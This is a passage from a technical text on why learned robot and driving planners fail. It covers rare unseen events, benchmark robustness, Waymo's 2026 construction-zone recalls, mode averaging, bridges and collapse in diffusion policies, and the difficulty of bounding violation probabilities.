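One remedy is to record demonstrations with obstacles present, but *VLPSA* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that this is expensive and that safety still degrades with new arrangements or obstacle shapes. It degrades because demonstrations around one obstacle don't determine how the planner will behave near a wider one, as Planners A and B illustrate. The other approach is to state the constraint explicitly and enforce it outside the learned model, as the safety filters in a later section do.

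### Events that careful experts avoid

Some situations are missing because they are rare. If an event occurs independently in a share p of runs, the chance that n recorded runs contain no example of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an event happens once in 10,000 runs, a dataset of 1,000 demonstrations has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. It takes about 6,900 demonstrations to have an even chance of recording at least one, and a model may learn very little from a single example.

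Good experts make this problem worse. A driver who slows down before a blind corner rarely needs an emergency stop, so recordings of the best drivers contain the fewest emergency stops. The expert laps in the last section's racing game had the same defect. Engineers may also filter out failures. When Fei and colleagues generated extra training data for LIBERO, they kept only successful runs. These runs can include recoveries, but the filter removes every example of a situation that the demonstrator failed to handle.

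Changing the arm's starting pose gives some idea of how models perform when the demonstrations contain no recoveries. Like a slip or a push, it puts the arm in a position that the demonstrations seldom or never passed through. All ten models Fei and colleagues tested did badly, with success rates between 3.5% and 46.2%. π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.0%, although the objects, camera and task were the same. The test only roughly approximates a near-collision, where the robot also has little time to react.

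Ordinary changes can also combine into a rare situation. If two changes act independently, and each leaves 80% of the normal success rate, the two together should leave 64%. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair of changes they studied, and the success rate was consistently lower than it would be if the changes acted independently. Testing one change at a time therefore overestimates success when changes combine. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, since 20 conditions that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations.

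### How much broader training helps

The strongest evidence for improvement comes from the same benchmarks. The table below gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus in per cent. The figures for π0.5 and ΔWAM come from *ΔWAM* (2026), which trains a policy to predict both how the scene will change and how to act. The other figures come from Fei and colleagues.

| Model | No change | New camera view | New starting pose | New object layout | All seven kinds of change |
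|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| The same model with extra training data | not given | 92.8 | 30.3 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 87.8 |

Fei and colleagues generated the extra training data, more than 20,000 runs in varied scenes, with the same kinds of change as the test. The data cut the failure rate under all changes from about 32% to about 20% and almost eliminated the weakness to new camera views. Even with this match between training and test, success from a new starting pose rose only to 30.3%. The result shows that broader data help against changes that engineers anticipate, but it provides little evidence about changes that nobody thought of.

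π0.5 made a larger advance without data tailored to the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a larger model with more diverse training data than its predecessors, though a comparison of finished models cannot separate the effect of size from that of data. *Faster-WAM* (2026) also lists its score of 85.7%, but takes the figure from earlier papers, so this is not an independent replication.

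The advance does not carry over to every robot. ΔWAM also includes results for RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to two-arm tasks. On these tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 78.4% to 58.6% overall, and to 27.6% with a new starting pose. ΔWAM's own policy did better overall, at 79.3%, but succeeded in only 19.1% of runs with a new camera view, which shows that a policy robust to one kind of change can be very weak against another.

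Small differences between the scores deserve little weight. ΔWAM scores 87.8% and π0.5 scores 85.7% when all test runs are pooled, but averaging the scores for the seven kinds of change gives ΔWAM 83.4% and π0.5 86.5%, so which policy leads depends on the averaging method. The training and testing set-up may matter even more. The ΔWAM paper lists a rerun of π0 that scored 69.4% overall and 61.0% with a new camera view, compared with 53.6% and 13.8% in the earlier run.

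The evidence from real robots is more limited. In one of ΔWAM's tests, a robot moved ingredients with a dexterous hand. When the testers replaced the tabletop background, π0.5's average progress score fell from 0.73 to 0.10, while the new policy's fell from 0.63 to 0.60. The difference is large, but each average comes from only three attempts.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a VLA succeeded in 65% of runs on sixteen trained tasks, in 25% on new variants of familiar objects, and almost never on tasks with new objects or motions. When a learned model of the robot's surroundings predicted the outcomes of eight proposed actions and selected the best, success rose to 77% on the trained tasks and 49% on the variants. It stayed near zero for new objects and motions, where selection could not help unless at least one of the proposed actions was good.

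The newest models therefore handle many changes that earlier models failed on, and some of the widely cited drops to zero no longer describe the best systems. These results still fall short of a safety guarantee, because a failure rate of 14% under known changes is far above the violation probabilities of 1 in 1,000 or less used as examples earlier, and a benchmark can only include changes that its designers thought of.

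### Waymo and the closed freeways

These benchmarks test robot arms in simulation, and Look's standing-car comparison in the first section is a similar closed-loop test for driving. Public roads also change in ways that no test designer chose. For instance, people may be working in a lane that was open to traffic the day before, while most of the road looks the same. In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into such construction closures.

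In May, Waymo paused freeway driving in several cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, to improve how its cars respond to construction zones (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

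The problem returned in the autumn. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November. Early that month, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the Route 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes.

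Waymo then also paused freeway driving in its other US markets but continued driving on surface streets. It told ABC News that the incidents the DMV raised had caused no injuries or collisions.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered 4,488 vehicles, all of Waymo's driverless cars. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one recall concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and it followed a collision. A car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed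 the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on 6 November.

The section on road miles examines Waymo's claim that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That claim and the DMV's finding can both be true, just as the hospital robot had a low average violation probability but still hit every half-open glass door.

The case does not prove that learned planners fail outside their demonstrations. Waymo said that its driving system and trajectory monitor both use AI, but from that statement we cannot tell how much of the planner's behaviour comes from recorded human driving and how much from simulation or explicit rules. Neither the DMV, in the ABC News report, nor Waymo, in the Reuters report, named a failed component. The perception system may have missed the cones or signs, the map may have shown the lane as open, or the planner may have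 planned a path into a lane that the car had correctly classified as closed. Each of these failures would need a different remedy, and a guarantee about the planner alone would cover only the last.

Fixing a known problem once was not enough. Waymo's cars entered closures again after the May pause and the June recall. They have also illegally passed stopped school buses. According to Claims Journal, most of those violations happened after the company said it had deployed a remedy, and NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed. Before Waymo's cars can return to California's freeways, the DMV wants evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

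## How planners represent several valid choices, and where they fail

The failures in the last section came from situations missing from the demonstrations, but a planner can also fail in a familiar situation when the demonstrations show more than one valid choice. In the running example, y = −1 and y = +1 are equally common in the data, and the obstacle lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The robot's behavior in this case depends on the kind of output its planner produces.

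### Averages and bell curves

Regression with a squared-error loss returns a single value m for y. Its average loss on the demonstrations is

½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1.

The loss is smallest at m = 0, in the middle of the obstacle, where it equals 1, compared with 2 on either of the expert's routes. Training therefore leads to a head-on collision instead of either correct route, a failure called mode averaging. If a share p of the runs pass on the right, the prediction with the smallest loss is 2p − 1, which hits the obstacle unless at least three quarters of the runs took the same side. With absolute error instead of squared error, training leads to the more common route, but if both routes are equally common, every value from −1 to +1 has the same loss.

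A planner can also return a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value. The Gaussian that best fits these data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m, because every demonstration lies 1 m from the mean. About 38% of its probability falls inside the obstacle, and its most likely value is the obstacle's centre.

A mixture of two Gaussians can place one curve on each route. If each curve has a standard deviation of 20 cm, 0.6% of samples hit the obstacle. At 10 cm, about 3 in 10 million do. These collisions come from the tails of the curves. Some of the safety filters in a later section work on each curve separately. However, the designer has to choose the number of curves, and if one curve covers both routes, 38% of its samples again hit the obstacle.

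### Why a smooth generator must cross the gap

Diffusion and flow policies don't need a fixed number of curves. Many of them compute the action as a deterministic function G of the observation and a random noise vector u. For a fixed observation, some values of u lead to the left route and others to the right. Neural networks are continuous functions, so as u moves continuously from a value that gives the left route to one that gives the right, G(u) has to pass through the actions in between, including those that hit the obstacle. These invalid actions between the modes form the bridge region.

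The probability of landing there depends on how steep G is. The Lipschitz constant L of G is the smallest number for which

|G(u) − G(u′)| ≤ L × |u − u′|

holds for every pair of noise values. Let d be the width of the gap, here 1 m. To carry the output across it, u has to move by at least d/L. If the noise is a single standard Gaussian variable and the two modes are equally likely, the crossing lies around u = 0, where the density of the noise is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4. For a small d/L, this gives

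bridge probability ≥ about 0.4 × d/L.

More noise dimensions don't help. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that for any set A of outputs and any distance r,

P(output within r of A) ≥ Φ(r/L + Φ⁻¹(P(output in A))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this inequality. If A is everything to the left of the obstacle and r is the width of the gap, the inequality gives a bridge probability of at least 2Φ(d/2L) − 1, which is about 0.4 d/L again.

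With L = 100, at least 0.4% of samples end up in the obstacle. Lowering this bridge probability to one in a million requires an L of about 400,000, at which a change of 0.0000025 in the noise can move the robot from one side of the obstacle to the other. A sampler can be this steep because it applies its network many times and the stretching multiplies. Ten steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 3.6 give a total close to 400,000. But training has to produce this stretching exactly where the routes divide, and engineers often limit the steepness of networks to keep training stable.

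The factor is 0.4 when the two routes are equally likely, 0.18 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.03 when they are 99% and 1%. A generator of limited steepness can therefore avoid the obstacle more often by rarely producing one of the routes.

A planner can avoid the problem by making a discrete choice first. For example, it can pick left or right at random and then run a separate generator for that side. The choice has no intermediate value and each generator covers only one mode, so no output has to fall in the gap between the modes. A Gaussian mixture works the same way, since sampling from it means picking one of the Gaussians and then drawing a point from it.

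### Bridges in measured policies

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, use the same geometry to limit how many modes a generator can represent. They count a mode as represented if it receives more than a probability τ. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two modes. The sets of noise values that lead to different modes are then at least Δ/L apart, so each can have a margin of Δ/2L around it without any overlap. All the sets and margins together have a probability of at most 1, which leads to

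number of represented modes ≤ 1 + c × L/Δ, with c = 2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ).

For τ = 1%, c is about 545. This is a loose limit, since sixteen modes need an L/Δ of only 0.03, and it says nothing about how often the generator produces invalid actions. A second result covers that. If N modes are represented, then

bridge probability ≥ (N − 1) × φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)) × Δ/2L,

where φ is the standard normal density. For two equal modes this is 0.2 Δ/L, half of the estimate above. With sixteen modes that each receive more than 1%, keeping the bridge probability down to 1% requires an L/Δ of at least 20.

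They then trained policies on four simulated navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. A policy received one image of the scene and returned a complete route of 60 steps, without replanning. In Circle there are two ways round the obstacles, and Sequential has two left-or-right decisions in a row. Radial has sixteen goals arranged in a ring, and Corridor has sixteen gaps between obstacles that all lead to the same goal. The results for a flow policy were:

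| Task | Valid routes | Measured steepness, L/Δ | Bridge fraction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

To measure the bridge fraction, Datres and colleagues picked pairs of noise vectors that led to different routes, moved from one to the other in 100 small steps, and counted how many of the points on the way gave an invalid route. The fraction therefore doesn't measure the share of bad samples in normal use. Their main text gives somewhat lower fractions for the two hard tasks, 0.46 and 0.55. The measured steepness is a lower limit on the true value. On Circle, the route switched between two neighbouring points, so a finer grid could have shown a steeper jump.

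The steep policies had almost no bridge and nearly always succeeded, as the theory predicts. However, the tasks also differ in their number of routes, and sixteen routes may be harder for other reasons. A model with discrete codes helps test whether bridges cause the failures, because it doesn't have to cross a gap between codes. Averaged over three training runs, it succeeded in 52% of runs on both hard tasks, while the flow policy succeeded in 44% on Corridor and 49% on Radial. If bridges caused most of the failures, one would expect a bigger improvement, although nothing forces the model to use a separate code for each route. Its training was also unstable, and on the easy Sequential task it failed completely in some training runs and averaged 67% success.

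Plain regression failed every run on all four tasks. Datres and colleagues tested policies on a real surgical robot, which had to grasp a piece of artificial bowel on either side of a sensitive spot. They recorded 45 demonstrations for each side and tested each policy 20 times. The regression policy grasped the sensitive spot in all 20 trials, while the flow policy did so in one and succeeded in the other 19. A latent-variable policy that had lost one of the two sides during training still succeeded in 17. The policy that could represent both sides did far better than the one that averaged them, but one harmful grasp in 20 would be unacceptable in surgery.

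### Do diffusion models escape the limit?

Salmona and colleagues also compared several kinds of generator on a simple target, an equal mixture of two bell curves. Generators that apply a network once either filled the gap between the curves with samples or missed part of the distribution. A diffusion model reproduced both curves well, even though its network was much less steep than the theory seems to require. The researchers think this is probably because the model applies its network repeatedly, as described above. The inequality applies to the whole sampling process, which can be very steep even if each step is not.

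A later experiment still found samples in the gap. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on data from three narrow bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, and drew 100 million samples. Some fell between neighbouring curves, where there was no training data. They call this mode interpolation.

A diffusion model generates a sample by following an estimate of the score, the direction in which the probability density rises fastest. The true score changes direction abruptly halfway between two modes, pointing to the left mode on one side and to the right mode on the other. In experiments by Aithal and colleagues, the network learned a smoothed version of this change, so some samples stopped between the modes. These samples disappeared when they replaced the learned score with the true one, and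 became rarer with more training data and more denoising steps.

They also became rarer when the researchers moved two of the curves further apart. This need not contradict the formula 0.4 d/L, in which a wider gap means a larger bridge only if L stays fixed, because a trained model can be steeper across one gap than across another. In two dimensions, interpolation occurred only between nearest neighbours.

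The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the main example of both, neighbouring curves were 20 standard deviations apart. Salmona and colleagues judged the overall shape of the distribution and found that the diffusion model left less probability in the gap than the competing models, but it could still have left some. Aithal and colleagues drew enough samples to see rare events. A histogram that looks right is therefore weak evidence about a collision rate of one in a million.

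Interpolation isn't always rare. A model trained on pictures with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon repeated a shape in about 5% of its own pictures. Aithal and colleagues found that the model's running prediction of the final result keeps fluctuating in such cases. Discarding samples with large fluctuations removed about 95% of the invalid ones in their artificial datasets. A reduction of that size would lower a bridge probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. For photographs of hands, the same test caught only 80% of those with missing or extra fingers and also discarded 19% of the correct ones.

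### When a mode disappears

A generator can also avoid the gap by producing only one of the routes, which is called mode collapse. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found mode collapse in ordinary diffusion policies. One of their tasks was Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They started the block half a turn away from its target, so turning clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good, and they mirrored the demonstrations so that every training batch contained equal numbers for each direction.

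Ten policies were trained from different random seeds, and each was run 50 times. On average, a policy turned the block in its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction. The preferred direction varied from seed to seed, so neither the data nor the geometry explains it. The average task score was about 95%, which does not reflect that each policy had mostly or entirely lost one of the two demonstrated directions.

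The cause lies in training rather than in diffusion itself. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues computed an ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations and ran it with the same number of steps, it produced both directions about equally often. From 256 different noise vectors, it generated outputs that matched 174 different demonstrated action chunks, while the trained policies' outputs matched 2.6 on average.

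Ordinary training adds a randomly drawn noise vector to each action chunk. A heavily noised "clockwise" chunk can look like a noised "anticlockwise" one, so the best prediction for both is close to their average. The network must learn to separate them as the noise decreases. If it doesn't learn this well enough, a small accidental bias determines the direction for almost every sample.

The proposed remedy pairs each chunk in a batch with a nearby noise vector. Different regions of the noise then tend to correspond to different modes, without anyone labelling them. On Push-T, this changed the split from 97.6/2.4 to 65/35 without lowering the score. The rarer mode also became more common in four other simulated tasks and two tasks with a real humanoid robot, but the success rate sometimes fell. In a task with four valid ways to turn an object, ordinary training lost one of them. The new method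 recovered it, but it succeeded in only 40% of attempts, and the overall success rate fell from 86.7% to 73.3%. On the humanoid, success fell from 75% to 60% in one task and from 100% to 90% in the other, with one trained policy per method.

Some policies do not collapse. The diffusion policy that Datres and colleagues trained on Circle used both routes about equally. Jia, An and colleagues show in *MARS Policy* (2026) that a flow policy kept all four routes of a navigation task. It is unclear which properties of a task or training run determine whether a policy collapses.

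A latent-variable planner can lose its modes in another way, with worse consequences. During training, an encoder turns each demonstrated action into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the code and the observation. A penalty with weight β keeps the codes close to the distribution the planner samples from when deployed. The code must carry at least one bit to distinguish two equally common routes. If the penalty is too strong, the code carries no information about the action, and the decoder returns the average of the routes.

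When Datres and colleagues varied β on Circle, the success rate was 97% at β = 0.01, 17% at 0.31 and zero from 0.62 upwards. On Sequential, it fell from 94% at 0.01 to zero at 0.04. They note that ACT, a well-known policy of this type, uses β = 10 by default and so probably has a single mode, though the threshold depends on the task and the scale of the loss. With a weak penalty (low β), the planner may instead draw codes that were not in the decoder's training data. For one of their policies, 72% of routes were valid when the codes came from demonstrations, but 57% were valid when the codes were drawn as they would be in use.

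In the running example, a diffusion policy that has collapsed onto the right-hand route is safe as long as that side is free. If someone parks a trolley there, the planner can't generate another route, even though half of the demonstrations went left. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the policy never generates the left-hand route. But 50 runs can't establish that it never does, since a mode with a weight of 1% would fail to appear in 50 independent runs about 60% of the time. The planner could therefore still go left in use, even if engineers have relied on it not doing so.

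### Changing sides between plans

A planner that samples only valid routes can still drive a robot into an obstacle if it keeps switching between them. Suppose the robot is ten steps away from the obstacle, heading for its centre, and can move 10 cm sideways in each step. Ten steps to the same side take it 1 m from the centre. If the planner instead replans at every step and chooses the side by a fair coin toss, the robot ends up less than half a metre from the centre in 89% of runs and hits the obstacle. The first plans were all valid, but the robot used up the distance to the obstacle by going back and forth.

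If the robot follows each plan for five steps, it makes only two choices. In half of the runs these are opposite and cancel out, and in the other half the robot passes safely. If it follows the first plan for all ten steps, it always passes. Averaging successive plans to smooth the motion would not help, because the average of a left-hand and a right-hand plan leads into the obstacle.

Real planners usually do better than the coin toss because the robot's own movement favors one route. Once it is 20 cm to the left, most nearby demonstrations went left. Datres and colleagues suggest that small deviations can commit a policy to one route in this way, and that replanning then keeps it there. The danger is greatest while the routes still overlap, or when the planner's observation doesn't show which way the robot has started to turn.

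Executing more actions before replanning keeps the robot committed to one choice, but it also delays the robot's reactions and lets errors build up. When Datres and colleagues trained a flow policy on Push-T to predict 30 actions at a time, it scored 0.81 out of 1 when it executed five of them before replanning and 0.62 when it executed all 30. Across their tests, executing two to five actions usually worked best.

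Jia and colleagues observe that a robot needs several options only at certain moments, such as at a junction. Their policy generates actions starting from random noise at those moments and from the robot's recent actions the rest of the time. A small network learns how to mix the two. Starting from recent actions should also make the robot less likely to change sides. In tests on real robots, the policy's average success rate was 16.67% higher than that of an ordinary flow policy, and it computed actions with 83% less delay.

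### How often demonstrations really offer a choice

Everything so far assumes that the demonstrations contain different responses to the same observation. Researchers often attribute the success of diffusion and flow policies to their ability to handle this variety. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 28 robot-learning benchmarks. They gave regression policies the same network architectures as flow policies, which earlier comparisons had often failed to do. Regression and flow policies performed about equally well on most benchmarks. Flow policies outperformed regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, all of which required high precision, such as tool hanging.

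They also looked for modes in what the flow policies produced. They chose situations with an apparent choice, such as a robot on the symmetry axis of the Push-T block, and drew many actions for each. The actions formed a single cluster every time. They then compared three ways of choosing an action: starting from zero noise, starting from random noise, and averaging the actions from 64 random draws. The scores were:

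| How the action is chosen | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Average of 64 actions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

In the running example, averaging would fail badly because the average of many left and right passes is close to y = 0. Setting the noise to zero would be no better if the generator treated both sides symmetrically. The small differences in the table are therefore good evidence that these policies don't have separate modes that matter for the task.

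They are weaker evidence about the demonstrations. A policy that has collapsed onto one mode would also pass both tests, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues found such a collapse on Push-T after training on balanced data. Pan and colleagues tested the data's role in a further experiment on tool hanging, where they replaced the human demonstrations with runs of a policy that always chooses the same action for the same observation. The flow policy still did better than regression, with a success rate of 72% compared with 64%, so its advantage can't come entirely from several modes in the data. With the human demonstrations, the rates had been 78% and 58%. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so human variety may explain part of the original advantage.

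Pan and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to two other features of flow policies. These policies compute the action in several steps, each with its own training target, and training adds noise to the intermediate results. A policy with just two such steps and no randomness when it runs matched the flow policies. On LIBERO's long tasks, it succeeded in 82.2% of runs, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression.

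Datres and colleagues estimated the number of separate modes in the demonstrations from what the experts did next in similar states, at 1,000 states per dataset. For sequences of ten actions, the average was 1.01 in LIBERO, 1.07 in Push-T and 1.14 in Kitchen. In the surgical grasping task, it was 1.47 for ten actions and 2.27 for 30, so the method does find multiple modes where they exist. As LIBERO's low average would suggest, regression did about as well there as the flow policy, with 93.6% success compared with 92.3%.

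This evidence matters for many manipulation tasks because, if the demonstrations rarely offer a choice, regression has little to average and an engineer gains little from a generator that might produce bridges. But the average number of modes per state can hide the few states that matter. LIBERO's exact average of 1.014 would result if 1.4% of states had two modes and the rest had one, so a run of several hundred steps could include a handful of real choices. The method also ignores any mode with a weight below 2.5%.

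When each observation has few modes, the choice between routes can also depend on tiny differences between observations. Pan and colleagues think this is common, because a few hundred demonstrations seldom include two conflicting actions for nearly the same camera image. A deterministic policy can then learn to switch abruptly from one route to the other as the observation changes. In the Kitchen task, where experts completed the subtasks in different orders, regression policies used about as many orders as flow policies.

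This changes when the robot collides but does not rule out collisions. Suppose a deterministic policy sends the robot left if it starts slightly left of centre and right if it starts slightly right. If the policy and the robot's dynamics are continuous, the robot's final position changes continuously with its starting position, so some starting positions in between must lead into the obstacle unless the robot stops. If the final position changes by at most 100 m per metre of starting position, the starting positions that lead to a collision span at least 1 cm. If starts are spread evenly over 1 m, at least 1% of runs begin there. The robot collides every time it starts in that range, as the hospital robot did with its glass door.

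Most of these benchmarks are also simulations in which objects rarely block the way. Datres and colleagues leave open whether large collections of real robot data contain as few choices, and Pan and colleagues leave the same question open for training on many tasks at once. Driving data come from many drivers, and one may overtake where another waits, so results from a simulated kitchen may not carry over to driving. The comparisons also measure success over hundreds or thousands of runs, far too few to reveal a bridge that causes one collision in a million runs.

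## Why the violation probability is hard to bound

Imitation errors, unfamiliar situations and badly represented modes can each make a planner unsafe. A guarantee has to account for all of them in one violation probability, the probability that the planner violates a constraint at any point in a run. One way to bound this probability is to compare the planner with the expert. If the expert rarely violates a constraint and the planner's runs closely resemble the expert's, the planner should rarely violate one either, but this resemblance is hard to measure.

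### Adding up the sources of risk

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Breaking a constraint is an event, so if two distributions of runs are 0.01 apart in total variation, their violation probabilities differ by at most one percentage point.

This makes it possible to go from the expert to the planner in training conditions, and from there to the planner in use, adding the distance each time:

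P(planner violates in use) ≤ P(expert violates in training conditions) + imitation gap + shift gap.

The imitation gap is the total variation distance between the distributions of the expert's runs and the planner's runs in training conditions. The shift gap is the same distance between the planner's runs before and after the environment shift. A run includes the positions and sizes of the obstacles, so a wider obstacle counts as a shift even if the robot drives as before.

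If the expert breaks a constraint in 0.001% of runs, and the imitation and shift gaps are 1% and 2%, the bound on the violation probability is 3.001%. A more careful expert would barely lower it. Engineers can reduce the expert's contribution to zero by training only on runs without violations, since the planner then imitates a distribution that contains none.

With a finite list of actions, the imitation gap is at most Hε, the bound given earlier on the probability of any deviation from a deterministic expert. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 per step gives a bound of 1% over 1,000 steps. If a fraction q of deployed runs involves new situations and nothing else changes, the shift gap is at most q. But a worn wheel that moves every path by a millimetre changes all the runs, and can raise the shift gap to its maximum of 1.

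### When tiny errors count as complete failures

Continuous actions cause the same problem for the imitation gap. Suppose the expert always passes the obstacle at exactly y = 1 and the planner always passes at y = 0.99. Neither hits the obstacle, but the event "y is exactly 1" has probability 1 for the expert and 0 for the planner, so the total variation distance is 1. The inequality then gives an upper bound of at least 1 on the violation probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

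For a deterministic expert, the total variation distance at a single step equals the share of actions that don't exactly match the expert's, which is practically all of them when actions are continuous. Rounding all actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that rounding introduces its own error, which can grow exponentially over the run.

Random variation in the expert's path can make the total variation distance between expert and planner small at each step, but the distance over a whole run can still be large. Suppose the expert's sideways position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the planner's follows the same distribution shifted by 1 cm. The distance at a single step is about 8%. If the variations are independent across steps and the planner's offset stays the same, the distance over 100 steps is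 68%, because the two are easier to tell apart after many steps.

Total variation distance is so strict because it bounds the difference in probability for every event, including events unrelated to safety. A collision is less sensitive to small deviations than the event "y is exactly 1", since in this example it takes a deviation of half a metre to cause one.

### Using the expert's safety margin

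The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of runs is the smallest average distance, in metres, that one has to move the runs of one distribution to turn it into the other. Here, the distance between two individual runs is the largest gap between the robot's positions at any step. In the example above, the Wasserstein distance is 1 cm.

To get a bound from it, pair each planner run with an expert run so that the average distance within the pairs is the Wasserstein distance W. Choose a margin m. If a planner run hits the obstacle, there are two possibilities: either the expert run in the pair came within m of the obstacle, or the two runs are at least m apart. An average distance of W means that at most a share W/m of the pairs can be that far apart, a fact known as Markov's inequality. Therefore

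P(planner violates) ≤ P(expert comes within m of the unsafe set) + W/m.

In the running example, the expert always keeps a distance of m = 0.5 m from the obstacle's edge. With W = 1 cm, the violation probability is at most 2%, whereas total variation distance gave no useful limit.

The margin can be chosen freely, but a larger one doesn't always give a tighter bound. If 5% of the expert's runs passed only 0.3 m from the edge, a margin of 0.5 m would give a bound of 5% + 2% = 7%, while a margin of 0.3 m would give 3.3%.

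An environment shift adds its own Wasserstein distance to W. A shift that moves the planner's runs by 5 cm on average raises the bound from 2% to 12%. If the obstacle changes too, the distance has to include the change in clearance.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, prove a bound of this type that needs no expert. They take a sample of whole trajectories and compute a region for each time step that contains most of them, even after moving each trajectory by up to a distance R. With a chosen level of confidence, the probability that a new trajectory leaves its regions at any step is at most

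ε + μ/R.

Here ε is a violation level computed from the sample, and μ is the largest Wasserstein distance the shift may have. If the regions stay clear of all obstacles, this also bounds the probability of a collision. For ε = 0.1%, R = 20 cm and μ = 1 cm, the bound is 5.1%. A larger R would reduce the bound but also enlarge the regions, and at some point they would no longer fit beside the obstacle.

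In a simulation with 1,000 trajectories of 25 steps, Pantazis and Chong slightly changed the starting positions and the disturbances, and the measured rate stayed below the bound. They warn that the term μ/R can become large after a major shift. Using the bound also requires knowing μ in advance, which is hard for a shift nobody has seen yet.

### Why a low training loss is not enough

Lowering the bound from 2% to one in a million with the same margin requires reducing the average distance from 1 cm to half a micrometre. This takes 20,000 times as many demonstrations if the distance is inversely proportional to their number, and 400 million times as many if it is inversely proportional to the square root of their number.

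The bound is weak because an average gives little information about rare large errors. One planner might always be 1 cm off and never hit anything. Another might copy the expert perfectly in 98% of runs and be half a metre off in the other 2%, hitting the obstacle's edge each time. Both have an average distance of 1 cm from the expert, and the second planner's violation probability equals the bound of 2%.

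Engineers who know more about a planner's large errors can accept a much less accurate planner. The table shows how accurate the planner must be for a margin of 0.5 m, depending on what engineers know about its deviations.

| Limit on the violation probability | Average distance | Root-mean-square distance | Standard deviation, if sideways deviations follow a centred bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
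| 2% | 1 cm | 7 cm | 24 cm |
| 0.1% | 0.5 mm | 1.6 cm | 16 cm |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005 mm | 0.5 mm | 11 cm |

The root-mean-square column uses the same argument with squared distances, which gives large errors more weight. Zhang and colleagues bound a squared distance of this kind for planners trained on noisy demonstrations. The last column is much less strict because it assumes that deviations follow a bell curve, which leaves almost no probability at large distances. But ordinary training does not ensure this, and a planner with several modes usually violates the assumption.

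A squared-error loss can underestimate the true root-mean-square distance because engineers compute it on a limited sample, which probably doesn't include the rare errors that matter. Suppose a planner is half a metre off in 1 run in 100,000 and otherwise perfect. Its true root-mean-square distance is 1.6 mm, but a test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of giving zero.

The loss also measures the wrong thing. It compares actions on the expert's states, while W compares complete runs, and compounding errors can make the second much larger than the first. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a limit on this growth for systems that remain stable while the planner steers. For a cost that changes no faster than the state and action do, the total excess cost is at most

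C/(1 − ρ) × (2 + L) × (total action error on the expert's states),

where C and ρ are the stability constants from before and L limits how strongly the planner's action changes with the state. For C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30.

To apply this to the robot, let the cost rise steadily from 0 at half a metre from the obstacle to 1 at its edge. An average error of 0.1 mm per step in the commanded position adds up to a total action error of 1 cm over 100 steps. The bound on the violation probability is then 30 × 0.01/0.5 = 60%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require a total action error of about 17 nanometres. The real violation probability may be far lower, but we can't establish this from a training loss.

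### A guarantee for experts who choose between routes

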